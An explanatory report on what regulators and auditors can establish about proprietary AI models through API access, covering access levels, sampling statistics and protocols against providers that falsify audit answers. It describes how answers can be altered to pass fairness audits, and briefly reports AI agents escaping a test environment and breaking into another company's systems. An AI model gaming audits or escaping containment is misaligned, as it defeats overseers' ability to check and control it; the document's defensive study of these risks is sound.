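# What regulators can require, and what auditors can prove, when a proprietary AI model is tested through an API

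## Who audits AI models, what access they get and what they can claim

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of the company behind it, to establish whether the model behaves as the company claims or as the law requires. Many widely used models are proprietary, meaning that the company that develops the model, called the provider, keeps it on its own servers and controls access to it. Outsiders use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Some auditors have only API access, while others can also examine the model's internal workings or consult the provider's documents and staff. The conclusions an auditor can defend depend on this access.

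Suppose a regulator suspects that a proprietary model used by employers to screen job applications treats women worse than men, and the regulator has only an API key. It can write résumés, send them in pairs that differ only in the applicant's first name, and count how often each version passes. If the women's versions are rejected more often, the regulator has evidence of unequal treatment. It does not yet know why, whether employers use the same version of the model, or whether the provider recognised the test and adjusted the answers. To settle any of these questions, it needs information or access that the law may or may not require the provider to give.

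Evidence from outputs alone can support a legal finding of discrimination. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness posted real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries and looked at who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs that men typically hold, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of the ads for jobs that women typically hold, such as preschool teacher. In February 2025 the Dutch College for Human Rights found indirect discrimination. The figures had raised a presumption of discrimination that Meta, Facebook's owner, could not rebut, so Global Witness never had to show how the algorithm worked. A regulator that carried the whole burden of proof would probably have needed more evidence. A company may also dispute such a finding. When France's rights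 watchdog ruled against Meta over job ads in October 2025, the company rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### What the auditor can see

The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied them to AI and extended them.

With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, and sees nothing else. The regulator submits a résumé and reads back "reject".

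Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer or selected activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output. For example, a model might answer "reject" for two résumés but assign "advance" a probability of 48% for one and 9% for the other. A single black-box query for each résumé would not reveal this difference.

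White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted), all its activations, and its gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if some internal number changed slightly. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further). For the hiring model, an auditor could look for an internal signal that tracks the applicant's sex, suppress it, and run the paired résumés again.

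Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about the model from sources such as training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results and staff. For example, the auditor might read the past hiring decisions the model was trained on, or ask an engineer why the team dropped a fairness test. This access is separate from the other three types, so an auditor can have many documents but no way to query the model, or the reverse.

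Researchers define these access categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list it under outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues treat the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues treat it as grey-box. Readers of an audit report therefore need more than the label "grey-box" to know what access the auditor had.

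An API can also give auditors more than black-box access. It can return probabilities, and a provider could even let auditors run any computation on the model remotely while preventing them from copying the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. They argue that black-box access alone is insufficient for a rigorous audit, but how far it falls short depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

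### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | General form | Example for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model did X at least once under these conditions. | It rejected Anna Clarke's résumé and advanced the same résumé under the name Adam Clarke. |
| Rate | The model does X this often on this set of inputs. | Over 2,000 pairs, it advanced 30% of the men's versions and 24% of the women's. |
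| Absence | The model cannot do X, or does X less often than this limit. | In no occupation does the gap between men and women exceed two percentage points. |
| Identity | The model that the auditor tested is the model the public uses. | Real applications go through the same version that answered the regulator. |
| Mechanism | The model does X because of this feature, objective or training choice. | It marks women down because it learned to penalise the word "women's". |
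| Process | The provider followed the procedures it described or the law requires. | The provider tested for sex bias before each release, as its documentation states. |

An existence claim is weak because it needs only one recorded case. Many models' outputs are partly random, so testing the Clarke pair again might give the opposite result.

Rate claims include differences between groups. The most common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of receiving the favourable outcome. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write it as the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for each group. In the table's example that is 30% minus 24%, or six percentage points. This result applies only to the 2,000 pairs. Male and female job applicants may differ in experience or wording as well as in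 name, so the gap among real applicants could be larger or smaller.

The choice of measure can also decide the verdict. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, in which the two sides made rate claims about different rates. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the rate of false alarms was different for Black and white defendants. The developer replied that the tool satisfied another definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for each group.

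Absence claims are much harder to support because they also cover inputs that nobody tried. In a sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for a short audit, three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion reports only what the testing found. A reader who takes it to mean "the system cannot help with cyberattacks" has turned it into an absence claim, which three weeks of testing may not support.

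Claims about a model's identity matter because models can differ greatly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models on pairs of résumés identical except for the name, and found that racial bias reversed direction from one generation of models to the next. An auditor who tested the older model while employers used the newer one would have been wrong about the direction of the bias. Such a mismatch can occur without any intent to deceive. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded.

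The standard hiring example for claims about mechanism is Amazon's résumé-ranking tool, which became public knowledge in 2018. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts that the tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". An outsider who thought to test for a pattern like that could find it by adding and removing the word. The test would show that the word changes the score, but not which training data led the model to respond that way, or whether the word matters in itself or as one of many cues to the applicant's sex.

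Process claims are about how the company works, so testing the model gives little evidence for them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited makers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Its auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, and read design documents and system specifications. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some providers had not tested accuracy adequately, and that others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone, and then used those guesses to monitor bias. The auditors could not have discovered this by submitting test résumés, however many they used. But to measure a gap between a tool's results for men and women, they would have had to rely on the providers' own figures or run queries themselves.

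### Honest and dishonest providers

A claim is sound when the evidence supports it at the stated confidence. That support often depends on an assumption about the provider.

Under the weaker standard, the auditor assumes the provider is honest, meaning that the API serves the real product, the model handles the auditor's queries like anyone else's, and the documents are accurate. Under the stricter standard, the auditor's claim must hold even if the provider tries to mislead. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can likewise change the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

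Brundage and colleagues build this distinction into a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At level one, an auditor works for a few weeks or months, mostly through an API, and largely trusts the company's statements. Level two involves months of work with grey-box access and many more documents, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Level three involves white-box access over several years and should catch most concealment. Level four adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, and is the only level meant to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. In January 2026 the group judged that levels three and four were not yet feasible, but thought that level three might become feasible in early 2027 and level four in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They guessed, with very high uncertainty, that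 a level-one audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that levels three and four would each cost several million dollars a year.

The stricter standard does not damage all findings equally. A provider that tampers with the regulator's test will normally do so to make the gap look smaller. If the regulator still measures six points, the possibility of tampering is no reason to dismiss the result; the true gap may well be worse. If the regulator measures no gap, the same possibility is fatal. Evidence against a provider therefore tends to survive distrust of the provider, and evidence in its favour tends not to. (The provider can still object that the résumés were unrealistic, or that employers use another version.)

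### Who holds the access

Laws and proposals on AI auditing describe five kinds of outside party. A regulator is a public authority with statutory powers. It may appoint an expert to use some of those powers on its behalf. The AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks (European Commission, *Article 92*). An auditor hired by the provider gets whatever access the contract grants. A vetted researcher has an authority's approval to receive certain data for a research project. Members of the public, including journalists and campaign groups, have ordinary user accounts.

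Vadlamani and colleagues classify auditors by the access they typically have. The provider's own teams have white-box access, regulators have grey- or white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers, civil society and users have black-box access. The classification describes common arrangements and gives no one a right to access, so a regulator without statutory power over a model has the same API access as any other user.

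Only the party named in a law can use the powers it grants. Section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a UK statute, lets the data protection regulator (since 30 September 2026 the Information Commission) serve an "assessment notice" on a company that handles personal data. The notice can require the company to admit the regulator's staff to its premises, show them documents and equipment, explain this material, and let them watch personal data being processed. It can also require the company to make staff available for interview, if those staff are willing. Universities and rejected applicants cannot serve such a notice, even if they suspect the company of a breach. They can complain to the regulator, but it may not act, and if it does, the documents go to the regulator.

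A regulator can extend its powers to someone else only where the law allows it. Since February 2026, an assessment notice may require the company to arrange and pay for a report on a specified matter by an "approved person". This role combines elements of a regulator's expert and a hired auditor. The mixture is sensible enough, because who pays can affect an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm good reason to keep its client happy.

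Auditors with deeper access can also be less independent. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who gets employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few such evaluators, who would see a great deal, with a large body of third-party auditors, who would see less but be more independent.

### Compelled, requested and volunteered access

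People often say that an auditor "has access" without saying what would happen if the provider refused. This matters in the ICO's work on recruitment, for example, because the regulator can get information in three ways.

A company must comply with an assessment notice, but it can appeal. The notice must state the consequences of failing to comply. An appeal normally suspends the duty to comply until the appeal is decided. If the regulator gives reasons for urgency, it can shorten the wait before the company must comply to seven days, or less if it also has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offence.

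Section 129 of the Data Protection Act 2018, by contrast, lets the ICO assess a company's practice only if the company consents. The ICO audited recruitment tools on this basis, and the companies accepted 97% of its 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. But companies that agree to an audit may well be better behaved than those that decline, so the findings do not show how the whole industry behaves.

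A company can also volunteer information to a regulator. For the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, more than 30 employers described their use of automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many were likely making decisions without meaningful human involvement, but said its findings came from voluntary engagement, not "an audit or investigation".

Most outside testing of the most capable AI models is voluntary for the developer. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers still decided whether to grant access, usually under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Developers can also set the terms of that access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues,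 the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

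## What can be measured from a model's outputs

Even if the provider is honest, the auditor sees only a small part of what the model does. That part is enough to support some claims, but for others the auditor has to infer how the model behaves on untested inputs.

### One recorded output

An existence claim needs no such inference, because it concerns only an output the auditor has already recorded. Regulators have acted on this kind of evidence against Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025 the social network X let its users edit posted photographs with Grok, and many used it to undress people. On 16 January 2026 California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends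 Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites news reports of Grok's images, an analysis of 20,000 of them that found more than half showed people in minimal clothing, and the "spicy mode" that xAI advertised. All of this evidence was available outside the company. The attorney general did not need to know why Grok produced the images, since he read California law as making them illegal to create whatever the reason. But a cease-and-desist letter is a demand, so he did not yet have to defend the evidence against a legal challenge.

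In the Netherlands, similar evidence was used in a case that the defendants did contest. Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies. On 6 March 2026 the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without their consent. Three days later Offlimits had Grok turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualised video. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) held that the video made it plausible that Grok still produced such images. It prohibited xAI from generating intimate images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty for non-compliance of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

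The companies argued that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok had refused. The judge found this insufficient to dispel the doubt, which is statistically reasonable. If a model complies with a prompt one time in 20, ten repeats will all end in refusal about 60% of the time. The companies had in effect made an absence claim, which a single counterexample can defeat. They also weakened that claim by arguing that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible and by admitting that they had not tested prompts that specified underage ages, because such prompts are prohibited.

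An existence claim still needs a good record. Before the hearing, the companies' lawyers asked Offlimits for the account and tool it had used, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. It is sensible for any auditor to record these details. Someone must also decide how to classify the output. Offlimits submitted images of a girl it estimated to be about 14, and the judge did not settle their legal status, partly because the girl was fictional and nobody could establish her age.

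Testing Grok's outputs cannot settle every legal question about it. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission began investigating whether X had adequately assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. This question concerns X's process, so the relevant evidence includes X's own risk reports. None of them assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote in December 2026.

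### How often: rates and sampling error

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. This estimate measures the scale of the harm, but not how often Grok complied with requests for such images, because it also depends on how many requests people made. To measure the rate of compliance, an auditor has to choose the requests and count how many Grok fulfils.

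To measure differences between groups, an auditor uses a finite set of queries to estimate the demographic parity gap in a whole population. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about providers that falsify their answers, gives the estimate as p₁ − p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of favourable answers in each group. The figure is exact if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the auditor's claim covers only the inputs tested. Extending the claim to the rest of the population introduces sampling error.

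The size of that error follows from elementary statistics. A share p estimated from n independent queries has a variance of p(1−p)/n. The auditor is subtracting one independent estimate from another, and in that case the two variances add. The square root of the total is the standard error, and in large samples about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The 95% margin for the gap is therefore

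1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1−p₀)/n₀)

If an auditor sends 200 queries per group and both rates are near one half, each rate has a variance of 0.25/200, or 0.00125, and the difference between them has a variance of 0.0025. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.05, so the 95% margin is ±0.098, or nearly ten percentage points. An auditor who measured a six-point gap in favour of men could not rule out that the model favours women by almost four points.

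Solving the same formula for n gives the number of queries per group that an auditor needs for a given margin. For a margin of ±0.01, that is 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.01², or about 19,200. Halving the margin quadruples the number of queries.

| Queries per group | 95% margin, rates near one half |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.8 percentage points |
| 800 | ±4.9 |
| 4,800 | ±2.0 |
| 19,200 | ±1.0 |

The margin of error is widest for rates near one half, because p(1−p) is largest there. In the hiring example, where the model advanced 30% of the men's versions and 24% of the women's over 2,000 pairs, the formula gives a gap of 6 points, plus or minus 2.7. That margin is too wide if the two résumés in each pair differ only in the name, because the model will usually treat both versions alike and much of the random variation cancels out. If the name changes the verdict in 8% of pairs (7% in the man's favour and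 1% in the woman's), a calculation based on those pairs gives a margin of about 1.2 points.

An auditor needs more queries to measure the gap separately in each occupation. Measuring it to within two points in each of 20 occupations takes about 4,800 queries per group in every occupation, or some 192,000 in all, if the résumés are unpaired and the rates are near one half. Even then, there is roughly a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 intervals misses the true gap. The auditor cannot replace new résumés with repeated queries, such as submitting the same 200 résumés a hundred times each. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it does not reduce the error from the choice of those 200 résumés. The margin also covers only sampling error, so even a narrow margin does not show that the result applies to real résumés if the test résumés do not resemble them.

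### Choosing queries to need fewer of them

Random sampling can waste queries on cases whose answers the auditor could have worked out. Suppose the hiring model gives each résumé a whole-number score from 0 to 100 and advances everyone at or above some cut-off. The auditor can calculate the scores but doesn't know the cut-off. It submits a résumé that scores 50. If the model rejects it, the cut-off must be higher, and the auditor tries 75. Each answer halves the range, so seven queries are enough to find the cut-off. If the auditor also knows how men's and women's scores are distributed, it can then calculate the gap exactly, whereas random sampling might have needed 38,000 queries to get within a point.

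*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. The auditor starts with the set of all models the company might be using. It chooses each query to minimize the number of further queries needed in the worst case, then eliminates the models that would have answered differently from the company's. It calculates the gap for every remaining model and stops once the largest and smallest gaps differ by at most 2ε, where ε is the error it will accept. The midpoint of those two gaps is then within ε of the true gap.

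For simple models, some methods can need far fewer queries than random sampling. With random sampling, the number of queries grows like 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error. For certain linear models, which add up weighted features and check whether the total is positive, Yan and Zhang cite methods that need only about d × log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features. Reducing the margin of error from ±0.1 to ±0.01 multiplies the number of queries by 100 for random sampling but only doubles it for these methods.

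This reduction in queries depends on strong assumptions. The auditor must know what family of models the company's model belongs to, and must know the make-up of the population to calculate the gap for each remaining candidate. Finding the best next query is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also offer a randomised algorithm that is practical where good solvers exist for two smaller problems. These methods are hard to apply to a large language model, because the set of models it might be is far too large to search.

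Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted the approach to language models by giving up some of its guarantees. Their method, BAFA, estimates the gap between groups in how reliably the audited model scores true cases above false ones. It trains two small stand-in models to match the answers received so far, pushing one towards the largest gap that still fits those answers and the other towards the smallest. It then queries the inputs on which the two disagree most.

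Hartmann and colleagues first tested BAFA on a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. They then had GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, predict people's occupations from short biographies, and compared its accuracy for men and women. BAFA needed 340 queries, and balanced sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the gap narrowed to 148 queries against 212.

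These counts are not directly comparable with the 19,200 above, because they use a different measure of fairness and a weaker standard, average error rather than a 95% margin. The experimenters also knew the true gap, so they could see when the error fell below the target. A real auditor would have to rely on the interval between the two stand-in models. That interval contained the true value over 95% of the time on the hate-speech task but less often on the biographies, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating it as a guarantee when the stand-ins are built differently from the audited model. BAFA seems a good way to get a useful estimate from a small number of queries, but a regulator who expects to defend the figure in court may prefer the larger random sample.

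### Never: absence claims and the rule of three

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 queries and finds no failures. The failure rate might be zero, or the auditor might have been lucky. If the true rate is p and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n queries is (1−p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

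For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 queries and no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about one query in 1,000. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 can still mean many failures if many people use the service. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in the last quarter of 2025, which comes from a marketing firm and is probably rough. If each of them made only one request a month, finding no failures in 3,000 test queries would be compatible with as many as 83,500 failures a month. To lower that limit to one expected failure a month, the auditor would need about 250 million queries with no failures.

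Even this limit holds only if the auditor draws its queries from the same mix of requests that the claim is about. A test of 3,000 questions typed in English puts no limit on the failure rate for questions in Dutch or for uploaded photographs. Sampling from real traffic solves that problem but can still miss failures concentrated in a rare kind of request. If the model always fails on a kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 of the total, a random sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing no such request. The auditor's statement about the average failure rate would still be correct, even though everyone who made that kind of request would get a failure.

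Adversarial users violate the assumption altogether, because they look for inputs that make the model fail and then reuse them. The prompt Offlimits used to get its video included a request for "a trumpet mouth" (in translation). No plausible random sample would have contained that prompt. At the hearing, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The first claim is fair as a point about testing. But the judge held that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right party to prevent the images.

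An auditor can imitate such users by deliberately attacking the model, which is called red-teaming. A successful attack shows that at least one input makes the model fail. If no attack works, the auditor still cannot report a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the next attacker is to try something different. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that, when testing for dangerous capabilities, sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator used.

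### Capability tests give lower bounds

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. The auditor usually wants to know what the model could do for a determined user, who can try any prompt, add any software tool and make any number of attempts. The auditor can try only some of these methods, and the best result among them may be lower than the best result possible. If the model solves 40 of 100 tasks, the auditor can conclude, sampling error aside, that it can solve at least 40 of them, but not that it is unable to solve the other 60.

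Several features of ordinary API access, including refusals, push the score down further. Suppose that of the 60 unsolved tasks, the model got 10 wrong and refused 50. Its score is 40%, but it solved 80% of the tasks it attempted, and a user who found a way around the refusals might see a success rate closer to 80%. Safety filters, which are separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs, also lower the score, and the auditor may be unable to tell a blocked answer from a missing ability. Charnock and colleagues note that providers can remove both obstacles without revealing the model's internals, by switching off the filters for the evaluator and supplying a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. Whether they should do so depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what ordinary users will encounter, the auditor should test the product with its safeguards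 on.

Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account can send, can leave the auditor with too few results for statistical significance, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They also limit repeated attempts, which matter a great deal for hard tasks. A model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten tries and an 87% chance in a hundred. An auditor limited to ten tries per task will often record a failure where a user who kept trying would eventually succeed.

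Time has a similar effect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had only a week. They write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build software that helps a model through long tasks, or rerun tests that broke. More time can also lower the estimate. Evaluators sometimes overstate a dangerous capability, and extra weeks would let them repeat a surprising success before reporting it.

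## When the provider knows which queries are the auditor's

In 2024, Japanese officials who worried about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram checked for them by searching keywords in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of the ads it runs. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually, their searches found no scam ads for four days in a row. Reuters based this account on internal Meta documents, in an investigation that the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2025) republished. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries.

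A Meta spokesman replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, since users no longer saw those ads either. But the searches were no longer a useful sample of the platform, so a regulator who found no scams under the usual keywords could conclude very little about ads that those keywords missed. Removing the ads was also cheaper than verifying every advertiser, which Meta feared Japan would demand. Meta estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Japan did not impose the requirement, although the documents cannot show that the clean-up was the reason.

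The provider of an AI model can go further than Meta did. It can give the auditor one answer and its customers another.

### How few answers have to change

Godinot and colleagues model this situation as a game. The auditor sends n queries, each belonging to one of two groups, and the model gives each a favourable or unfavourable answer. The auditor calculates the demographic parity gap and passes the model if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε. The provider sees every query before replying, can tell which group it belongs to (a first name on a résumé is usually enough), and can overwrite any answer. It doesn't change the model its customers use.

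Suppose the true gap on these queries, d_true, is larger than ε. To pass, the provider must change at least m answers, where

m ≥ ⌈(|d_true| − ε) × n_min⌉

Here n_min is the size of the smaller group, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

To prove the bound, suppose the model favours men. The provider can narrow the gap by turning a man's acceptance into a rejection, which lowers the men's rate by one divided by the number of men, or by turning a woman's rejection into an acceptance, which raises the women's rate by one divided by the number of women. Each change shrinks the gap by at most 1/n_min, so m changes shrink it by at most m/n_min. To pass, the provider has to shrink the gap by at least |d_true| − ε, so m must be at least n_min(|d_true| − ε). The provider can usually achieve this minimum by changing answers only in the smaller group.

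Godinot and colleagues give the example of 400 queries, half from each group, and a model whose gap between the groups exceeds the tolerance by one percentage point. To hide the excess, the provider needs to change 0.01 × 200 answers, which is two. This makes cheating look a little easier than it is, because an audit of that size could not reliably detect a one-point excess. But hiding a ten-point excess takes only 20 changes, or 5% of the answers, and only four changes if 40 of the 400 résumés are women's.

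The same arithmetic applies to the hiring model that advanced 30% of 2,000 men's résumés and 24% of 2,000 women's. If the regulator tolerates a two-point gap, the provider can pass by advancing 80 more women, which changes 2% of the model's 4,000 answers.

### Check queries

An auditor can try to catch such changes by including some queries whose true answers it already knows. Godinot and colleagues call these queries canaries. The auditor might send 20 résumés through an ordinary customer account, record the answers, and later include the same résumés in the official audit. If the provider changes any of those 20 answers, the auditor will see the mismatch.

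The chance of this depends on how many answers the provider changes. If it changes m of n answers, a check query that it cannot recognise has an m/n chance of being among them. Let q be the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check query. Each check then catches the provider with probability qm/n and misses with probability 1 − qm/n. With k checks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

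1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Suppose an audit of 400 queries includes 20 check queries, and the provider cannot recognise any of the checks, so q = 1. If the provider changes two answers, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. If it changes 40, enough to hide a 20-point excess in a balanced audit, the chance is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the provider recognises half of the checks, the 88% falls to 64%.

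Check queries are therefore much better at exposing large manipulations than small ones. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two changed answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to more than 300 of the 400 queries in advance. With that many known answers, it could estimate the gap fairly well without the provider's help.

Godinot and colleagues allow the auditor to get the known answers from the provider's public API or from people paid to label the queries. Human labels record what the answer should be, so a mismatch may only mean that the model got the query wrong. The public API shows the answers customers get, but a model whose outputs are partly random can give different answers to the same query without any manipulation. The auditor would have to repeat each check to find out how often that happens.

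### Hiding the queries in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol to stop the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading a database entry without revealing to the database's owner which entry was read.

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of N inputs, such as 10,000 résumés. Either side can propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or removals.
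2. The provider runs its model on the whole set and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the table. The digest does not reveal the answers, but it lets the auditor check later that the provider has not altered them.
3. The auditor picks n inputs at random and retrieves their answers. For each one, it sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies each entry in its table by the matching number, adds up the results without decrypting anything, and returns the encrypted total.
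4. The auditor decrypts the answers, calculates the gap and looks for mismatches among its check queries.

The third step is easiest to see with a tiny table. If the answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third, its list is 0, 0, 1, 0. The total is 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1, which is the third answer. The provider performs the same arithmetic on the whole table whichever entry the auditor wants, so the work gives nothing away. (The actual protocol arranges the table in rows and columns to save time.)

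A provider that wants to cheat now has to shrink the gap across the whole candidate set. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing this many answers:

⌈(|d_C| − ε + γ) × N_min⌉, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

Here d_C is the true gap on the candidate set, and N_min is the size of that set's smaller group. The extra term, γ, is a safety margin, needed because a random sample may show a larger gap than the candidate set does. The chance that the two gaps differ by γ or more is at most 4 × exp(−γ² × n_min / 2). Setting that limit equal to δ and solving for γ gives the formula. For a balanced audit of 400 queries and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is 21 points, which is more than most regulators would tolerate as a gap. When ε is smaller than γ, the most a provider can do is erase the gap completely, which still leaves less than the full margin.

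Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and calculated how this would affect detection if the provider tried to hide half of its gap. The table shows four of the seven combinations of dataset and protected group they tested, with 50 check queries and q = 0.8.

| Data and groups | True gap | Changes, known queries | Changes, hidden queries | Detection, known | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
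| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding which queries are the auditor's often nearly doubles the chance of detection, but this depends on how cautious the provider is. Detection depends on the share of answers the provider changes, and a larger candidate set does not raise that share by itself. For COMPAS and race, the provider has to change 39 of 1,389 answers to erase half the gap when it knows the queries, and about 78 of 2,778 when it has to cover the candidate set, which is 2.8% in both cases. The other 78 changes in the table come from the safety margin, which was larger than ε in all seven tests, so the calculation assumes that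 the provider erases the whole gap.

The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with the chosen probability, but a provider willing to take more risk could make fewer. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing, it could skip the margin and face the same 68% risk of detection as before. Its chance of passing undetected would still fall, from 32% in an ordinary audit to about 16%. The protocol therefore helps, but less than one might expect from the number of changed answers.

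The cryptography itself requires little time or data. Retrieving an answer from a 128 KiB table, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about one millisecond and 8 KiB of data. With an 8 GiB table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude the set-up and the computation needed to run the model on every candidate. For a large language model, that computation would probably be the largest part of the work.

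A harder problem is that the provider still knows the candidate set. It could answer all 10,000 résumés with a fairer model than the one its customers get, and only the check queries or other outside evidence would expose this. The candidate set also has to resemble real use and include enough people from the smaller group. In the hate-speech test that group made up only 8% of the set, which partly explains the low detection rate. Godinot and colleagues call their protocol a proof of concept and discuss a stronger version, in which the auditor sends encrypted inputs through the model itself and needs no shared candidate set. Running a neural network on encrypted inputs is still slow and often requires changes to the model. (Cryptographic proofs can also tie answers to a particular model, which is a separate safeguard.)

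### Using knowledge the provider does not have

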